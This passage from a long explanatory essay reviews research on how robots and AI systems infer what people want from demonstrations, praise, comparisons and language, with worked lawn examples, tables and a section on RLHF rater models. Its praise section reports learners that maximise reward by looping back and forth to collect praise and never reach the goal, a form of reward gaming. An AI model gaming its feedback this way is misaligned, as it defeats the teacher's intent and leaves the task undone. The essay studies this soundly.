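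They explain how this can happen by separating two measures of a model. Its *predictive likelihood* is the probability it gives to the observed behaviour when the rewards are known. Its *inferential likelihood* is the probability that a learner using the model would give to the true rewards after seeing the behaviour. For n demonstrations d with true rewards r,

predictive likelihood = product of P_model(dᵢ | rᵢ)

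inferential likelihood = product of P_model(dᵢ | rᵢ) P(rᵢ) / Σ P_model(dᵢ | r′) P(r′)

Designers usually fit models of people to predict their behavior, but a robot that has to find out what somebody wants needs a model that helps it infer that correctly. Milli and Dragan prove with a small example that one model can predict a person's behavior better than another and still lead to worse inferences about what the person wants.

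The paper's example is abstract, but it fits the lawn if we add a third route, along the road. Somebody has recorded nine walks, three where walking on the grass was allowed and six where it was forbidden. Models A and B differ only in their predictions about people who may not cross the grass.

| | Grass | Pavement | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks observed, grass allowed | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Walks observed, grass forbidden | 0 | 2 | 4 |
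| Models A and B, grass allowed | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model A, grass forbidden | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model B, grass forbidden | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model A matches the observed frequencies exactly. Its predictive likelihood is

(2/3)² × (1/3) × (1/3)² × (2/3)⁴ = (2/3)⁶ (1/3)³ ≈ 0.0033.

Model B gives

(2/3)² × (1/3) × (2/3)² × (1/3)⁴ = (2/3)⁴ (1/3)⁵ ≈ 0.0008,

so A predicts the walks four times as well.

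For the inference, only the three walks on the pavement matter, because under both models a walk on the grass proves that grass is allowed and a walk along the road proves that it isn't. With equal priors, a learner that uses model A gives each hypothesis a probability of ½ after seeing the pavement. Its inferential likelihood is (½)³ = 0.125. A learner that uses model B gives "allowed" a probability of ⅓ and "forbidden" a probability of ⅔. Grass was allowed on one of the pavement walks and forbidden on the other two, so its inferential likelihood is

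(1/3) × (2/3)² = 4/27 ≈ 0.148.

Model B predicts worse and infers better, which proves the claim. (One version of the paper has (2/3)³ in place of (2/3)². That would make the result 0.099 and reverse the conclusion, but the nine observations give the square.)

The learner does better with model B, despite its wrong frequencies, because the learner's prior is also wrong and model B's error happens to compensate. The prior gives the two hypotheses equal weight, although grass was forbidden on two thirds of the recorded walks. With priors of ⅓ and ⅔, the learner would also reach 0.148 using model A, but would fall to 0.128 using model B. A completely accurate model with an accurate prior does at least as well on average as any other combination.

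This explanation can't account for the coloured grid, because the experiment used all eight combinations equally often, so the learners' equal priors were correct. But even with a correct prior, the model that predicts behaviour better can lead to worse inferences, as long as both models have faults. Suppose that people always set off on their left foot, and that they cross the lawn ¾ of the time if walking on the grass is allowed and ¼ of the time if it is forbidden. One model predicts the left foot with certainty but gives crossing a probability of ½ in either case. A second model has the right probabilities for crossing but gives the left foot a probability of only ½. The first model gives every walk a probability of ½, while the second never gives one more than ⅜. The first therefore predicts every walk better, but a robot that used it would never learn whether walking on the grass is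 allowed.

Something similar may have happened with the teachers. Most of a teaching model's predictive success can come from predicting their many returns to squares they had already visited, while the few steps that distinguish a dangerous colour from a safe one have little effect on the fit. Milli and Dragan suggest fitting models directly to the inferential measure, but note that this is harder to compute because every change to the model also changes what the learner would conclude about all the other rewards.

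Dragan later took a more hopeful view of better models in a short talk, *Optimized Misalignment* (2023), which reported theoretical work on how errors in a model of the human affect the inferred reward. An arbitrarily small error can ruin the inferred reward if it falls in the wrong place. But if human behaviour is *log-concave* in the reward parameters, a better model of the human guarantees a better model of the reward. Log-concave means that the logarithm of the probability of what the human does, plotted against the reward parameters, never curves upwards. A Boltzmann-rational choice between a few options has this property when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Dragan thinks that real behaviour probably lacks the property but comes close, and concludes that improving models of people is likely to help. This doesn't contradict the example of the nine walks, which doesn't assume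 log-concavity. The talk doesn't address whether deliberate teaching comes as close to log-concave as ordinary behaviour does.

### Mismatched cooks

The results from Malik and colleagues' cooking game are more favourable to pragmatic inference. They simulated four kinds of human in the version with three ingredients and four recipes. Two followed the solution of the cooperative game, and so taught, and two acted as if the robot had nothing to learn. In each pair, one was perfectly rational and the other Boltzmann-rational. They then trained one robot to expect each kind of human and tested every robot with every kind. The table gives the percentage of games that ended with the right meal.

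| The human is | Robot expects a perfect teacher | Robot expects a noisy teacher | Robot expects a perfect literal human | Robot expects a noisy literal human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect teacher | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| A noisy teacher | 96 | 97 | 97 | 75 |
| A perfect literal human | 74 | 69 | 70 | 67 |
| A noisy literal human | 36 | 41 | 38 | 48 |

The human's behaviour affects success far more than the robot's expectations do. Averaged over the four robots, the noisy human succeeds 91% of the time if she teaches and 41% if she doesn't. The four robots' averages range only from 66% to 77%.

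With noisy humans, the results follow Milli and Dragan's ranking: 97% for a teacher with a pragmatic robot, 75% for a teacher with a literal robot, 48% for a literal human with a literal robot, and 41% for a literal human with a pragmatic robot. But the pragmatic robot gains more with a teacher (about 22 points) than it loses with a literal human (about 7). By the inequality above, it does better on average than the literal robot if the chance that the human teaches is more than about 26%.

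That small loss disappears when the human is perfect. The robot that expects a perfect teacher makes the right meal for a perfect literal human 74% of the time, compared with 70% for the robot that correctly expects her to be literal. The difference is presumably chance, because a true best response to a literal human can't do worse on average than any other strategy.

The robots' ranking in the table also depends on whether a designer looks at the worst case or the average. The robot that expects a noisy literal human has the best worst case of the four, at 48%, but the lowest average. It attributes choices to noise so readily that it fails a quarter of the time even with a perfect teacher. The robot that expects a *perfect* literal human does as well with teachers as the pragmatic robots do. So in this game, a literal robot's results with teachers depend heavily on how many mistakes it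 expects the human to make, which the labels "literal" and "pragmatic" don't specify.

These humans are all simulated, which limits how far the results can be used to answer Milli and Dragan's. Every teacher in the table follows the same solution that the robot's designers computed, including arbitrary signals such as waiting to ask for a sandwich. A real cook might use other signals that the robot has not learned to expect. The teachers also expect a pragmatic robot, whereas the pedagogic human in the ranking expects a literal one.

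In a follow-up, Malik and colleagues tested somewhat less tidy behaviour, using 20 kinds of human, ten who taught and ten who didn't. Some were Boltzmann-rational with more or less noise, and others chose the best action but took a random one 1% or 10% of the time. Half of the 20 also had a bias towards waiting, worth 0.25 points each time, compared with 1 point for the right meal. This bias is a good test because a cook who likes to wait may send a signal she doesn't intend. Teams still did much better when the human taught, and teaching made them less sensitive to her other faults. But the experimenters could specify these random slips and this one fixed habit in advance, whereas nobody had specified the departures that made the pragmatic learner fail on the coloured grid.

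The two papers favour different robots, but they agree that the larger gains come from the person. Malik and colleagues want to find ways for a robot to encourage the people it works with to teach it. Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach, and suspect that simpler ones may be better for this. A person teaching a literal learner only has to imagine how her actions would look to someone who took them at face value, but to teach a pragmatic learner well, she also has to guess what it expects a teacher to do.

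## How a learner can use teaching without depending on it

The literal learner is the safer choice for a robot that knows nothing about the person, but it learns less than it could from a good teacher. To learn more, the robot can infer whether the person is teaching at the same time as it infers what she wants. It can hold back when none of the rewards it is considering explains what she did. It can also show her what it has understood, which helps her teach no matter what it assumes about her.

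### Inferring whether she is teaching

Most robots assume that everybody teaches in the same way. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, proposed that the robot keep a joint belief over the reward r and the kind of human h, and update both after each action:

b′(r, h) ∝ P(a | s, r, h) × b(r, h)

The designer specifies the candidate rewards, the possible kinds of human, a model of how each kind chooses, and a prior over the combinations of reward and kind of human. The robot updates this prior after observing the human's behavior. Summing the updated probabilities over the kinds of human gives the robot's belief about the reward, and summing them over the rewards gives the probability that the human is teaching. The literal and pragmatic learners are special cases in which one kind of human has a probability of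 1.

Let p be the probability that the person on the lawn is teaching, and suppose that p starts at ½. If grass is allowed, the literal human takes the pavement with probability ½ and the teacher with α = 1 takes it with probability ¼, which averages 3/8. Both always take it if grass is forbidden. After one walk on the pavement, the robot concludes

P(allowed | pavement) = (3/8 × ½) / (3/8 × ½ + 1 × ½) = 3/11.

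This lies between the literal learner's ⅓ and the pragmatic learner's 1/5. It is exactly the break-even point for the delivery in the previous section, where the short cut gains 4 points if grass is allowed and loses 1.5 if it isn't. The robot would take the short cut, as the literal learner does, if p were slightly lower, and would keep to the pavement if p were slightly higher.

The robot also finds out something about the person. If she crosses the grass, p rises to

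(¾ × ½) / (¾ × ½ + ½ × ½) = 3/5,

and if she takes the pavement, it falls to 5/11. One walk is weak evidence, so the robot needs to see her several times. Suppose it watches her pass ten different lawns, each allowed with probability ½. A literal human will cross 2.5 of them on average and a teacher 3.75. Each crossing multiplies the odds that she is teaching by 1.5, and each walk on the pavement multiplies them by 5/6, so the robot will treat her as a teacher at the eleventh lawn if she has crossed at least four. If half of all people teach, a delivery there earns the robot 1.29 points on average. Either fixed assumption would earn 1.25, and a robot that knew for certain whether she was teaching would earn 1.38. Ten lawns are therefore enough for about a third of the possible gain.

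Losey and O'Malley tested the idea on a simulated robot that sorts ten screws into short and long. The person points to one short screw, and the robot guesses the cut-off from that choice. Some people point to a short screw at random. Others tend to choose the longest one that still counts as short, so a robot that expects this can infer the cut-off almost exactly. In a test with 100,000 simulated people, half of each kind, the robot that inferred both the cut-off and the person's strategy made fewer errors than robots that assumed everyone used the same strategy.

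### What a correct prior guarantees

With a correct prior, this learner does at least as well on average as either fixed assumption. The reason is the definition of a best response. Let H_p be a person drawn from the population, who teaches with probability p. A robot with the right joint prior chooses the action with the highest average payoff after everything it has seen, so it plays the best response to H_p, and by definition

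U(H_p, BR(H_p)) ≥ U(H_p, R) for every robot policy R.

The literal and pragmatic learners are two of those policies. On a single lawn, the robot copies whichever does better at that p. Over many lawns, it can beat both because it can treat different people differently.

The guarantee covers the average across people, so an individual can still do worse. If nine people in ten teach, the robot will keep off the lawn after a first walk on the pavement. The tenth person, who does not teach, will then get 1 point, whereas a literal learner would have got her 1.25.

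A wrong prior can erase the advantage at first, but the robot can correct the prior as it gets more evidence. In one of Losey and O'Malley's simulations, 90% of people pointed to the longest short screw, but the robot initially assumed that both strategies were equally common. A robot that averaged over the strategies without updating did worse than one that assumed the common strategy. A robot that kept updating did better than both over time, and approached the performance of one that knew each person's strategy in advance.

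More evidence doesn't help a robot if none of its models of people fits the real person. Suppose someone is in a hurry every morning and crosses every lawn she's allowed to, but wears good shoes in the evening and crosses none. If the robot watches her pass ten lawns in the morning and cross five of them, p rises to about ¾. When she takes the pavement in the evening, the robot lowers its belief that grass is allowed to 0.24 and gives up the short cut. Her evening walk was no evidence about whether grass is allowed, so the belief should have stayed at ½. A literal learner would have lowered its belief only to ⅓, taken the short cut and earned 1.25 points on average, while the robot that tried to work out what kind of person she was earns nothing.

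The robot failed because it chose the model that best predicted her mornings. As before, the model that best predicts behaviour need not be the best one for inferring rewards. This is a reason for caution about the whole approach, since Milli and Dragan's mixture of the two models did not help on the coloured grid. But the accuracy they plot is for a robot that uses the same mixture for everyone. The best-fitting mixtures differed widely between people, so inferring each person's mixture might still do better. Losey and O'Malley also assume that a person keeps one strategy and that nothing the robot does will change it. They suggest giving older evidence less weight if that is wrong.

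### Input that no hypothesis explains

A robot can also check whether *any* of its hypotheses accounts for what the person did. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studies robot arms that learn from being pushed. A person might push an arm away because it is too close to her. If the robot considers only height above the table, and the push also happens to lower the arm, the robot will learn to carry things lower.

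Their remedy rests on effort. The robot takes the change that a push u made to the features it knows about, and computes the smallest push u* that would have made the same change. Its confidence that the push concerned those features is

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of directions in which she can push. In two dimensions, a push of 3 units down and 4 sideways lowers the arm as much as a push of 3 straight down. The squared efforts are 25 and 9, so β̂ is 2/32, or about 0.06. With only half a unit sideways, the difference in effort is 0.25 and β̂ is 4. A person who wanted the arm lower would hardly have pushed so far sideways, so the robot infers in the first case that she probably wanted something else.

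To turn β̂ into a probability, Bobu and colleagues recorded 12 people correcting a moving arm that held a cup. They calculated β̂ with and without the corrected feature in the robot's list, and it was significantly higher with the feature. The robot uses these recordings to estimate how likely a new push is to be relevant. The less likely that is, the more the robot shrinks its usual update, and it learns nothing from a push it is certain is irrelevant.

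In the user study, another 12 participants corrected an arm that carried the cup too high or at the wrong angle. The robot's model included the feature they were correcting in only two of the four tasks. The cautious robot had significantly lower regret than one that learned fully from every push when the feature was missing (p = 0.001), and the two were practically indistinguishable when it was included. Participants also noticed less unintended learning with the cautious robot. A home robot might benefit less, because ten of the 12 participants had technical backgrounds and the robot had already been given examples of irrelevant pushes from the same kind of task.

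The right response to low confidence depends on the robot's job. Bobu (2020), in *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input*, suggests that if a misunderstanding would be serious, the robot should stop and ask, and that if it already knows the task and is only accommodating preferences, it should ignore the input. She says the method's greatest drawback is that a wrong hypothesis can sometimes explain the input perfectly well. For example, someone who keeps to the pavement because a dog is asleep on the lawn behaves exactly as if grass were forbidden, so the robot's confidence stays high and it learns the wrong thing.

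### Noise or message?

Bobu and colleagues' robot was not designed with teaching in mind, and whether it would ignore a teacher's detours, which look inefficient, depends on their form. It would not ignore an exaggerated push straight down, because it compares the push with the easiest way to lower the arm by the same amount. But a route with loops is inefficient under every reward the robot considers, so the robot might ignore it.

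Suppose that, in the lawn example with errors, the robot infers the reward and also considers two levels of confidence in its model, equally likely at first: either the person has a temperature of 1, or she acts at random. She crosses the lawn three times, walking back round by the pavement in between, and each return loses her 3 points. She would turn back less than 5% of the time at a temperature of 1, but half the time if she acted at random, so two returns convince the robot that she is acting at random. Its belief that grass is allowed stays at 0.50, whereas a literal learner with a fixed temperature would have reached 0.99. Her extra effort taught the cautious robot less than a single crossing without any returns, which would have raised its belief to 0.62.

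The problem is that the robot's only alternative explanation is that the human is acting at random. We can add a third kind of human, a teacher who takes permitted grass 79% of the time and forbidden grass 3% of the time, and who turns back after half of her crossings. If all three kinds are equally likely at first, the same walk raises the probability that the human is teaching to about ⅔ and the probability that grass is allowed to 0.83.

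People seem to do something like this. Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, showed participants a moving dot that stood for a person walking, and asked whether she was trying to communicate with someone watching from above. The less a path looked like an efficient way of getting anywhere, the more communicative people thought it was (a correlation of 0.80, and 0.87 in a replication). Repeating a movement raised the ratings further. When borders on the map gave the walker a practical reason for the same paths, the average rating fell from 4.6 to 3.0 out of 7.

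Royka and colleagues' model of these judgements adds up how probable the path would be under every practical goal the walker could have. A low total means that no practical goal explains the path, which the model counts as a sign of communication. Bobu and colleagues' robot does a similar calculation, but learns less when no goal explains the behaviour. Both responses can be right, depending on what else might have produced the behaviour. In a setting where communication was unlikely, people had no particular trouble finding practical reasons for even the oddest paths. Repetition helps distinguish communication from accident, because people seldom stumble three times in the same way. Royka and colleagues' model takes no special account of repetition, and it underestimated how communicative repetitive paths looked.

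Recent psychology also suggests that people first decide whether somebody means to tell them something. *Expectation violations signal goals in novel human communication* (2025) contrasts ordinary speech, where being predictable helps, with improvised signals, where a sender may do something inefficient to direct the receiver's attention. In *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action* (2025), listeners learning new words in six experiments drew pragmatic inferences from gestures much as they did from words, but stopped when the movements before a word weren't part of a deliberate attempt to communicate. A robot that first checked whether somebody meant to communicate would still need a model of how teachers behave, and Royka and colleagues' experiments examine how people notice that there is a message, not how they work out what it is.

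### Showing the teacher what the robot expects

The robot could make the person's job easier instead of trying to read her better. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, had the learner signal, before each of the teacher's actions, what it thought she would do. It averages its prediction over its belief b about the reward:

predicted action = the a that maximises Σ P(a | s, r) × b(r)

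The robot could, for instance, look towards the box where it predicts an object belongs as the teacher picks the object up, moving faster when it is more confident. The teacher can then see the robot's mistakes without stopping to test it, and choose her next example to correct them.

In the online experiment, 87 people taught a virtual character to sort objects into three bins. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the closest bin, and objects in an outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. Everyone taught first without feedback and then with it. Huang and colleagues varied what the learner assumed at the start.

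| The learner at the start | What it learned, with feedback | The teacher's estimate of what it knew, with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Has no favourite rule | No different | More accurate for both rules |
| Strongly expects the closest bin | Better | No significant change |
| Cannot take shape into account | Worse | More accurate for the shape rule |

Feedback improved learning only when the learner had a wrong expectation that examples could correct. With feedback, people showed this learner more objects from the outer ring, where it was making mistakes. They did the same with the learner that couldn't take shape into account, and kept trying for longer before they realised it would never learn the rule. Since feedback always came second, practice might explain some of the gain, but practice alone should also have helped the learner with no favourite rule, which didn't improve.

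Huang and colleagues then repeated the task with a PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms, that expected the closest bin and turned its head towards the bin it predicted. They didn't tell the 17 students what the head movements meant, and only nine worked it out. Those nine chose more outer-ring objects with feedback, and their robot learned significantly more. The other eight thought the robot was nodding or looking at where the object had come from, and their teaching showed no such improvement. Yet these eight also reported that the head movements made it easier to tell what the robot knew and when to stop, which suggests that a signal people misread can make them more confident without making them better teachers.

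The actions a robot predicts also reveal its belief only when different beliefs lead to different predictions. On the lawn, a literal learner expects the pavement with probability 1 − b/2, where b is the probability it assigns to grass being allowed. This never falls below ½, so the robot would look towards the pavement whatever it believed. Only its speed would show the teacher what it believed, and hardly any of the students noticed that the speed varied. The teacher would learn more on a lawn where crossing the grass is a short cut, because a robot that thinks grass is allowed would look at the grass there.

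A robot's cues can waste a teacher's effort when they don't correspond to any learning. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 papers on people teaching robots and compares when each robot learned with when it appeared to learn. In several, the robot learned nothing, but scripted movements and glances made it look attentive, and people exaggerated their actions and changed their timing to help it. When a robot gave no sign of what it knew, people tended to give redundant demonstrations. The review is preliminary and covers a small selection of papers, but it suggests that Losey and O'Malley's assumption of a fixed strategy will fail for any robot that visibly reacts, because people change how they teach in response to what they see.

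### Correcting the teacher's picture of the robot

A teacher's idea of what the robot knows can also go out of date. If one member of a household teaches it on Monday and another on Thursday, the first may later repeat Thursday's lesson. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, Mirenzi and Admoni (2026) let the robot correct a teacher's outdated idea before she starts. The teacher gives a lesson by building two arrangements of objects and saying which is better. The robot uses the same kind of comparison to show her something it has already learned.

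The robot can choose what to tell the teacher by summarising its own belief, or by estimating what she thinks it believes and picking the true statement that would most correct her view. To make that estimate, the robot assumes that she remembers her own lessons and takes in each statement it makes.

In simulations with four teachers taking turns, the number of rounds needed grew in proportion to the number of features in the reward. Teachers who always knew what the robot believed needed about 0.8 rounds per feature, and those who knew only about their own lessons needed 1.1. Statements aimed at the teacher's errors reduced the 1.1 to 0.95, but summaries stopped helping at 20 or more features. A robot that instead chose its own comparisons to ask about needed 1.6 rounds per feature, more than it needed even with poorly informed teachers.

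With people, the effects were small. Mirenzi and Admoni asked 101 participants to teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup, taking turns with a simulated teacher whose lessons they couldn't see. The robot ended up closer to the true reward with targeted statements than with none. The average gain was 0.30 standard deviations of the difference between each participant's results with and without the statements. If those differences follow a bell curve, about 62% of people did better with the statements. Targeted statements also beat summaries on this measure, but their advantage was not significant for the improvement from participants' own lessons.

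Other researchers have the robot identify what it still lacks. In one condition of the coffee-carrying study in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the robot showed its best guess at the right movement, and the person had to spot the fault. In another, the robot said in words what it didn't understand. This is less work for the person because she doesn't have to diagnose the fault, but the robot can only describe gaps it can detect.

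### Training the teacher or simplifying the learner

Training can help people as well, and the large gains that Sun and colleagues got from novices suggest it could help a lot. Whether the benefit lasts once the guidance stops is an open question. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* is designed to test this, but 18 of its 26 participants had some experience of machine learning and ten had a lot, so they may have understood what a learner needs more easily than most people would.

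The lawn example shows why a simpler robot might be easier to teach, as Milli and Dragan suspect. When a teacher takes the pavement past a new lawn, a literal learner's belief that grass is allowed falls to 1/3, whoever she is. If the robot instead infers whether she is teaching, its belief could fall anywhere from 1/5 to 1/3, depending on how she has behaved at other lawns. To predict the result, she would have to keep track of how strongly the robot believes she is teaching. The flexibility that protects the robot against a wrong assumption therefore makes it harder for her to choose a good demonstration.

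Milli and Dragan didn't test the suggestion, and the evidence is mixed. Most participants in Malik and colleagues' pilot preferred the pragmatic robot to the simpler one. But in Huang and colleagues' online study, some people taught a learner that always moved at the same speed and so gave no sign of its confidence. Compared with the other teachers, they found it easier to know when to stop, were happier to teach their learner again, and taught it about as well, though they also tended to overestimate how well it had learned the shape rule.

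## Teaching through feedback, comparisons and language

People also teach robots by praising them, by picking the better of two attempts, and by explaining what they want. A person who crosses a lawn gets to the other side whether or not a robot learns from it, but saying "good" to a robot achieves nothing unless the robot responds. A literal human, who isn't trying to teach, would therefore have no reason to say it. So a robot can't interpret praise as ordinary behaviour that happens to be informative. It needs another assumption about how people choose their signals.

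### One formula for many signals

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed treating every signal as a choice. To interpret a signal, the robot needs the set C of options the person chose from and a *grounding function* ψ, which translates each option into robot behaviour. The robot then assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

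Here r(ψ(c)) is the reward for the behaviour that option c stands for, and the sum runs over all the options. If an option could stand for several behaviours, the robot averages their rewards. As before, β is the inverse temperature, and the robot uses Bayes' rule to turn the formula into a belief about r.

| Signal | What she could have chosen | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Either of two recorded attempts | The attempt itself |
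| Demonstration | Any path | The path itself |
| Off switch | Switching the robot off or leaving it on | Stopping where it is, or carrying on |
| Praise or scolding | Either one | What the robot did, or what she had expected it to do |
| Sentence | Any sentence under consideration | A random pick from the behaviours that fit it |

To learn from a person pressing its off switch, a robot needs to know what else the person could have done and what each choice would make the robot do. It can't assign a reward to the button press itself, but it can compare stopping with carrying on. Since the person could have left the switch alone, the robot can infer that whatever it was about to do was worse than stopping.

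The set of options is the riskier part. In a comparison, the robot knows both options because it showed them to the person. Otherwise it has to guess which alternatives she had in mind, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make its estimate of the reward worse.

The formula represents teaching through the grounding function. This function maps a demonstration to itself, so the demonstrator is literal and picks a path for the reward it earns. A sentence earns no reward itself, so the function maps it to what a listener would do if they took the words at face value. The speaker therefore chooses her words for their effect on a literal listener, and a robot that applies Bayes' rule to her choice is a pragmatic learner. For language, the formula is equivalent to the rational speech acts model, a standard account of how listeners infer more than the words literally say.

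Suppose a robot at the edge of a lawn hears "Don't cross the grass". It could obey by taking the pavement or by standing still, but if the person wanted it to stand still, she could have said "Wait". Let these be the only two sentences, let the robot earn 1 point for doing what she wants and 0 otherwise, and let β be 5. "Don't cross the grass" is worth half a point on average, whichever action she wants. "Wait" is worth 1 point if she wants the robot to stand still and 0 if she wants it to take the pavement. She will then say "Don't cross the grass" 92% of the time if she wants the robot to take the pavement and 8% of the time if she wants it to stand still. With equal priors, the robot is 92% sure that it should take the pavement.

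A different grounding would turn the demonstrator into a teacher too. Her walk across the lawn could stand for the ten deliveries that a literal robot would then make over the grass, worth 10 points if grass is allowed. At β = 1, she would almost always cross when grass is allowed, whereas the literal human crosses half the time.

Jeon and colleagues combine several signals by multiplying their probabilities, which assumes that each signal depends only on the reward. A teacher violates this assumption because she chooses each signal to clarify what the earlier ones left unclear. If she has already said that grass is allowed, she may later walk on the pavement without meaning anything by it. A pragmatic learner that considered the walk separately would still count it as evidence that grass is forbidden.

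The type of signal a person chooses can also be informative. If someone switches the robot off instead of correcting it or explaining, that suggests stopping it was the better response. A robot can also ask for the type of signal that will teach it most. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, the robot learned most from demonstrations when it knew little and from comparisons later.

### Praise as a sign or as a prize

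Ordinary reinforcement learning treats praise as reward, so the learner tries to collect as much of it as possible. A learner could instead treat praise as a sign that it did the right thing. It would then look for the target policy π* that best explains the feedback f it has received:

P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) × product of P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, π*)

The two readings often lead to the same behaviour, but not when the learner can return to where it started. Suppose a person wants a robot to walk three steps along the pavement to a gate, where the walk ends. She gives 1 point of praise for each step towards the gate and stays silent when the robot steps back. With γ = 0.9, walking straight to the gate earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 points. A robot that walks to one step short of the gate, then steps back and forth for ever, earns about 5.74 points and never arrives, even though she praises only correct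 steps.

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) call such a loop a positive reward cycle. Ng, Harada and Russell analysed this problem in 1999. The teacher can remove the cycle by taking away a point for every backward step, which reduces the value of going back and forth to about 1.47. The bonus in the belief-planning model rules out endless loops in much the same way.

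People should therefore avoid these cycles if they use praise as an incentive, but needn't worry about them if they use it as a sign. Ho and colleagues used this difference to test how people use praise. Participants had to teach a virtual dog to follow a path up one side of a nine-tile grid and along the top to a house, without entering the four garden tiles. In the first experiment, 39 people rated single steps by 24 different dogs on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats.

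In 36 of the 39 sets of ratings, a dog that cared only about rewards would have gained by repeating at least one loop. Twice as many people then did the task with either purely physical feedback, such as shocks and treats, or purely verbal feedback. The results were much the same, so people did not reserve treats for motivating the dog and words for informing it.

However, not all the ratings suit a learner that simply treats praise as "right step" and punishment as "wrong step". Fifteen people praised correct steps and punished incorrect ones, but another 16 praised any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction. Such a learner would sometimes go the wrong way if taught by the second group. These people may have been teaching "stay on the path" first and planning to teach the way to the house later.

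A second pair of experiments tested whether people switch to incentives as a dog improves. Each person taught a single dog that got better whatever they did. After two perfect days, the dog walked a six-step loop through the garden, and people's feedback for the loop totaled +0.67 on average, where a single treat counts as 1. After seven perfect days, the total was 0.19, which Ho and colleagues couldn't distinguish from zero. Praise for correct steps had faded but not disappeared. This is weaker support for the communication account, since fading praise would eventually stop this loop from earning a positive total.

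The most convincing test used learners that responded to the feedback. In three experiments with 180 people each, participants taught one of six algorithms for ten simulated days. Two algorithms treated feedback as a sign, and the other four tried to maximise it. People taught all six to stay on the path, but only the first two reliably learned to go into the house. The other four walked up and down the path collecting praise. Algorithms that were better at maximising reward were generally harder to teach.

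The participants saw this happening and expected a bonus based on the learner's final performance, but they did not reduce their praise for intermediate steps to stop it. All six algorithms learned the task when a simulated teacher instead gave a large reward at the house and punished steps backwards or into the garden. People kept to their own strategy even when the learner was shown as a four-year-old boy instead of a dog.

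This is stronger evidence than we have for deliberate teaching by demonstration, because people kept trying to communicate even when it was failing. That persistence should also worry designers who hope users will adapt to whatever the robot does with their feedback. A related paper, *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it gets the message across, which makes little sense if punishment works only by being unpleasant.

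### Praise that depends on past performance

A learner that treats praise as evidence must still work out what the praise indicates. A parent may cheer a toddler's three steps and ignore them a year later. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people give feedback to a learner in this way. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile quickly without crossing green ones. For two rounds, each dog either walked through the green, took a detour around it, or took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour, and the experimenters compared how participants rated its first step.

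They suggest that people's feedback resembles the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better it is than what the learner usually does:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here both values assume that the learner keeps following its current policy. Suppose walking through the green is worth 0 points, the detour 6 and the best route 10. The advantage of the detour then depends on the dog's habits. The table shows this example beside the experiment's average ratings, which were on a scale from −50 to 50.

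| What the dog did before | Advantage of the detour | Average rating of its first step |
|---|---|---|
| Walked through the green | +6 | +9.8 |
| Took the detour | 0 | −18.3 |
| Took the best route | −4 | −10.8 |

People rewarded a bad dog for a step but punished a better dog for the same step. No fixed score for each step could reproduce that. But the advantage doesn't explain the middle row either, because it predicts a rating near zero for a dog that does what it always does. Perhaps people also compare the dog with the ideal, or lose patience when it fails to improve.

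A learner that ignores this dependence can forget what it has learned. TAMER, an earlier algorithm, predicts the feedback for each action and takes the action with the highest prediction. MacGlashan and colleagues used it to train a small wheeled robot to stay put when it saw a ball and move forward when it saw only a cylinder. They taught it to stay by giving it a rapid burst of rewards. Later, with both objects in view, they rewarded it just once for staying. That was less reward than TAMER had predicted, so its estimate for staying fell and the robot moved forward.

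Their own algorithm, COACH, treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage, so any praise makes an action more likely and any scolding makes it less likely. The teacher can therefore praise less over time without undoing the lesson, and can reward a mediocre action now but punish it once the learner can do better. The robot learned five behaviours this way in under two minutes each, but the trainer was a co-author who knew the algorithm, so the demonstration doesn't show how well ordinary users would do.

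### What a comparison assumes about the rater

Researchers have since given much more attention to comparisons, which are central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train large language models. A rater sees two outputs, A and B, and picks the one she prefers. From many such votes, the developer fits a reward model, a program that predicts how good an output is, and trains the system to produce outputs that score well. The usual rule for interpreting a vote goes back to Bradley and Terry (1952):

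P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is the formula for reward-rational choice with two options and β set to 1. The developer looks for the rewards that make the recorded votes most probable. If raters pick A three times in four, the fitted difference between r(A) and r(B) is ln 3, or about 1.1.

This formula assumes a literal rater, whose vote depends on how good the two outputs are, not on what the system currently does or will learn from her. Suppose instead that she votes to correct the system. An assistant can answer with or without a warning, and every rater values an answer with a warning 0.5 more, so literal raters should choose it 62% of the time. By chance, 88 of the first 100 votes favoured the warning, so the reward model estimates the difference as ln(88/12), or about 2. A new rater notices that the assistant warns people about everything. She likes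 warnings too, but she votes against them in all 42 of her comparisons to correct this.

| Who casts the next votes | Total votes for the warning | Inferred difference (true value 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| One literal rater, 42 votes | 114 of 142 | 1.40 |
| One correcting rater, 42 votes | 88 of 142 | 0.49 |
| Five correcting raters, 42 votes each | 88 of 310 | −0.93 |

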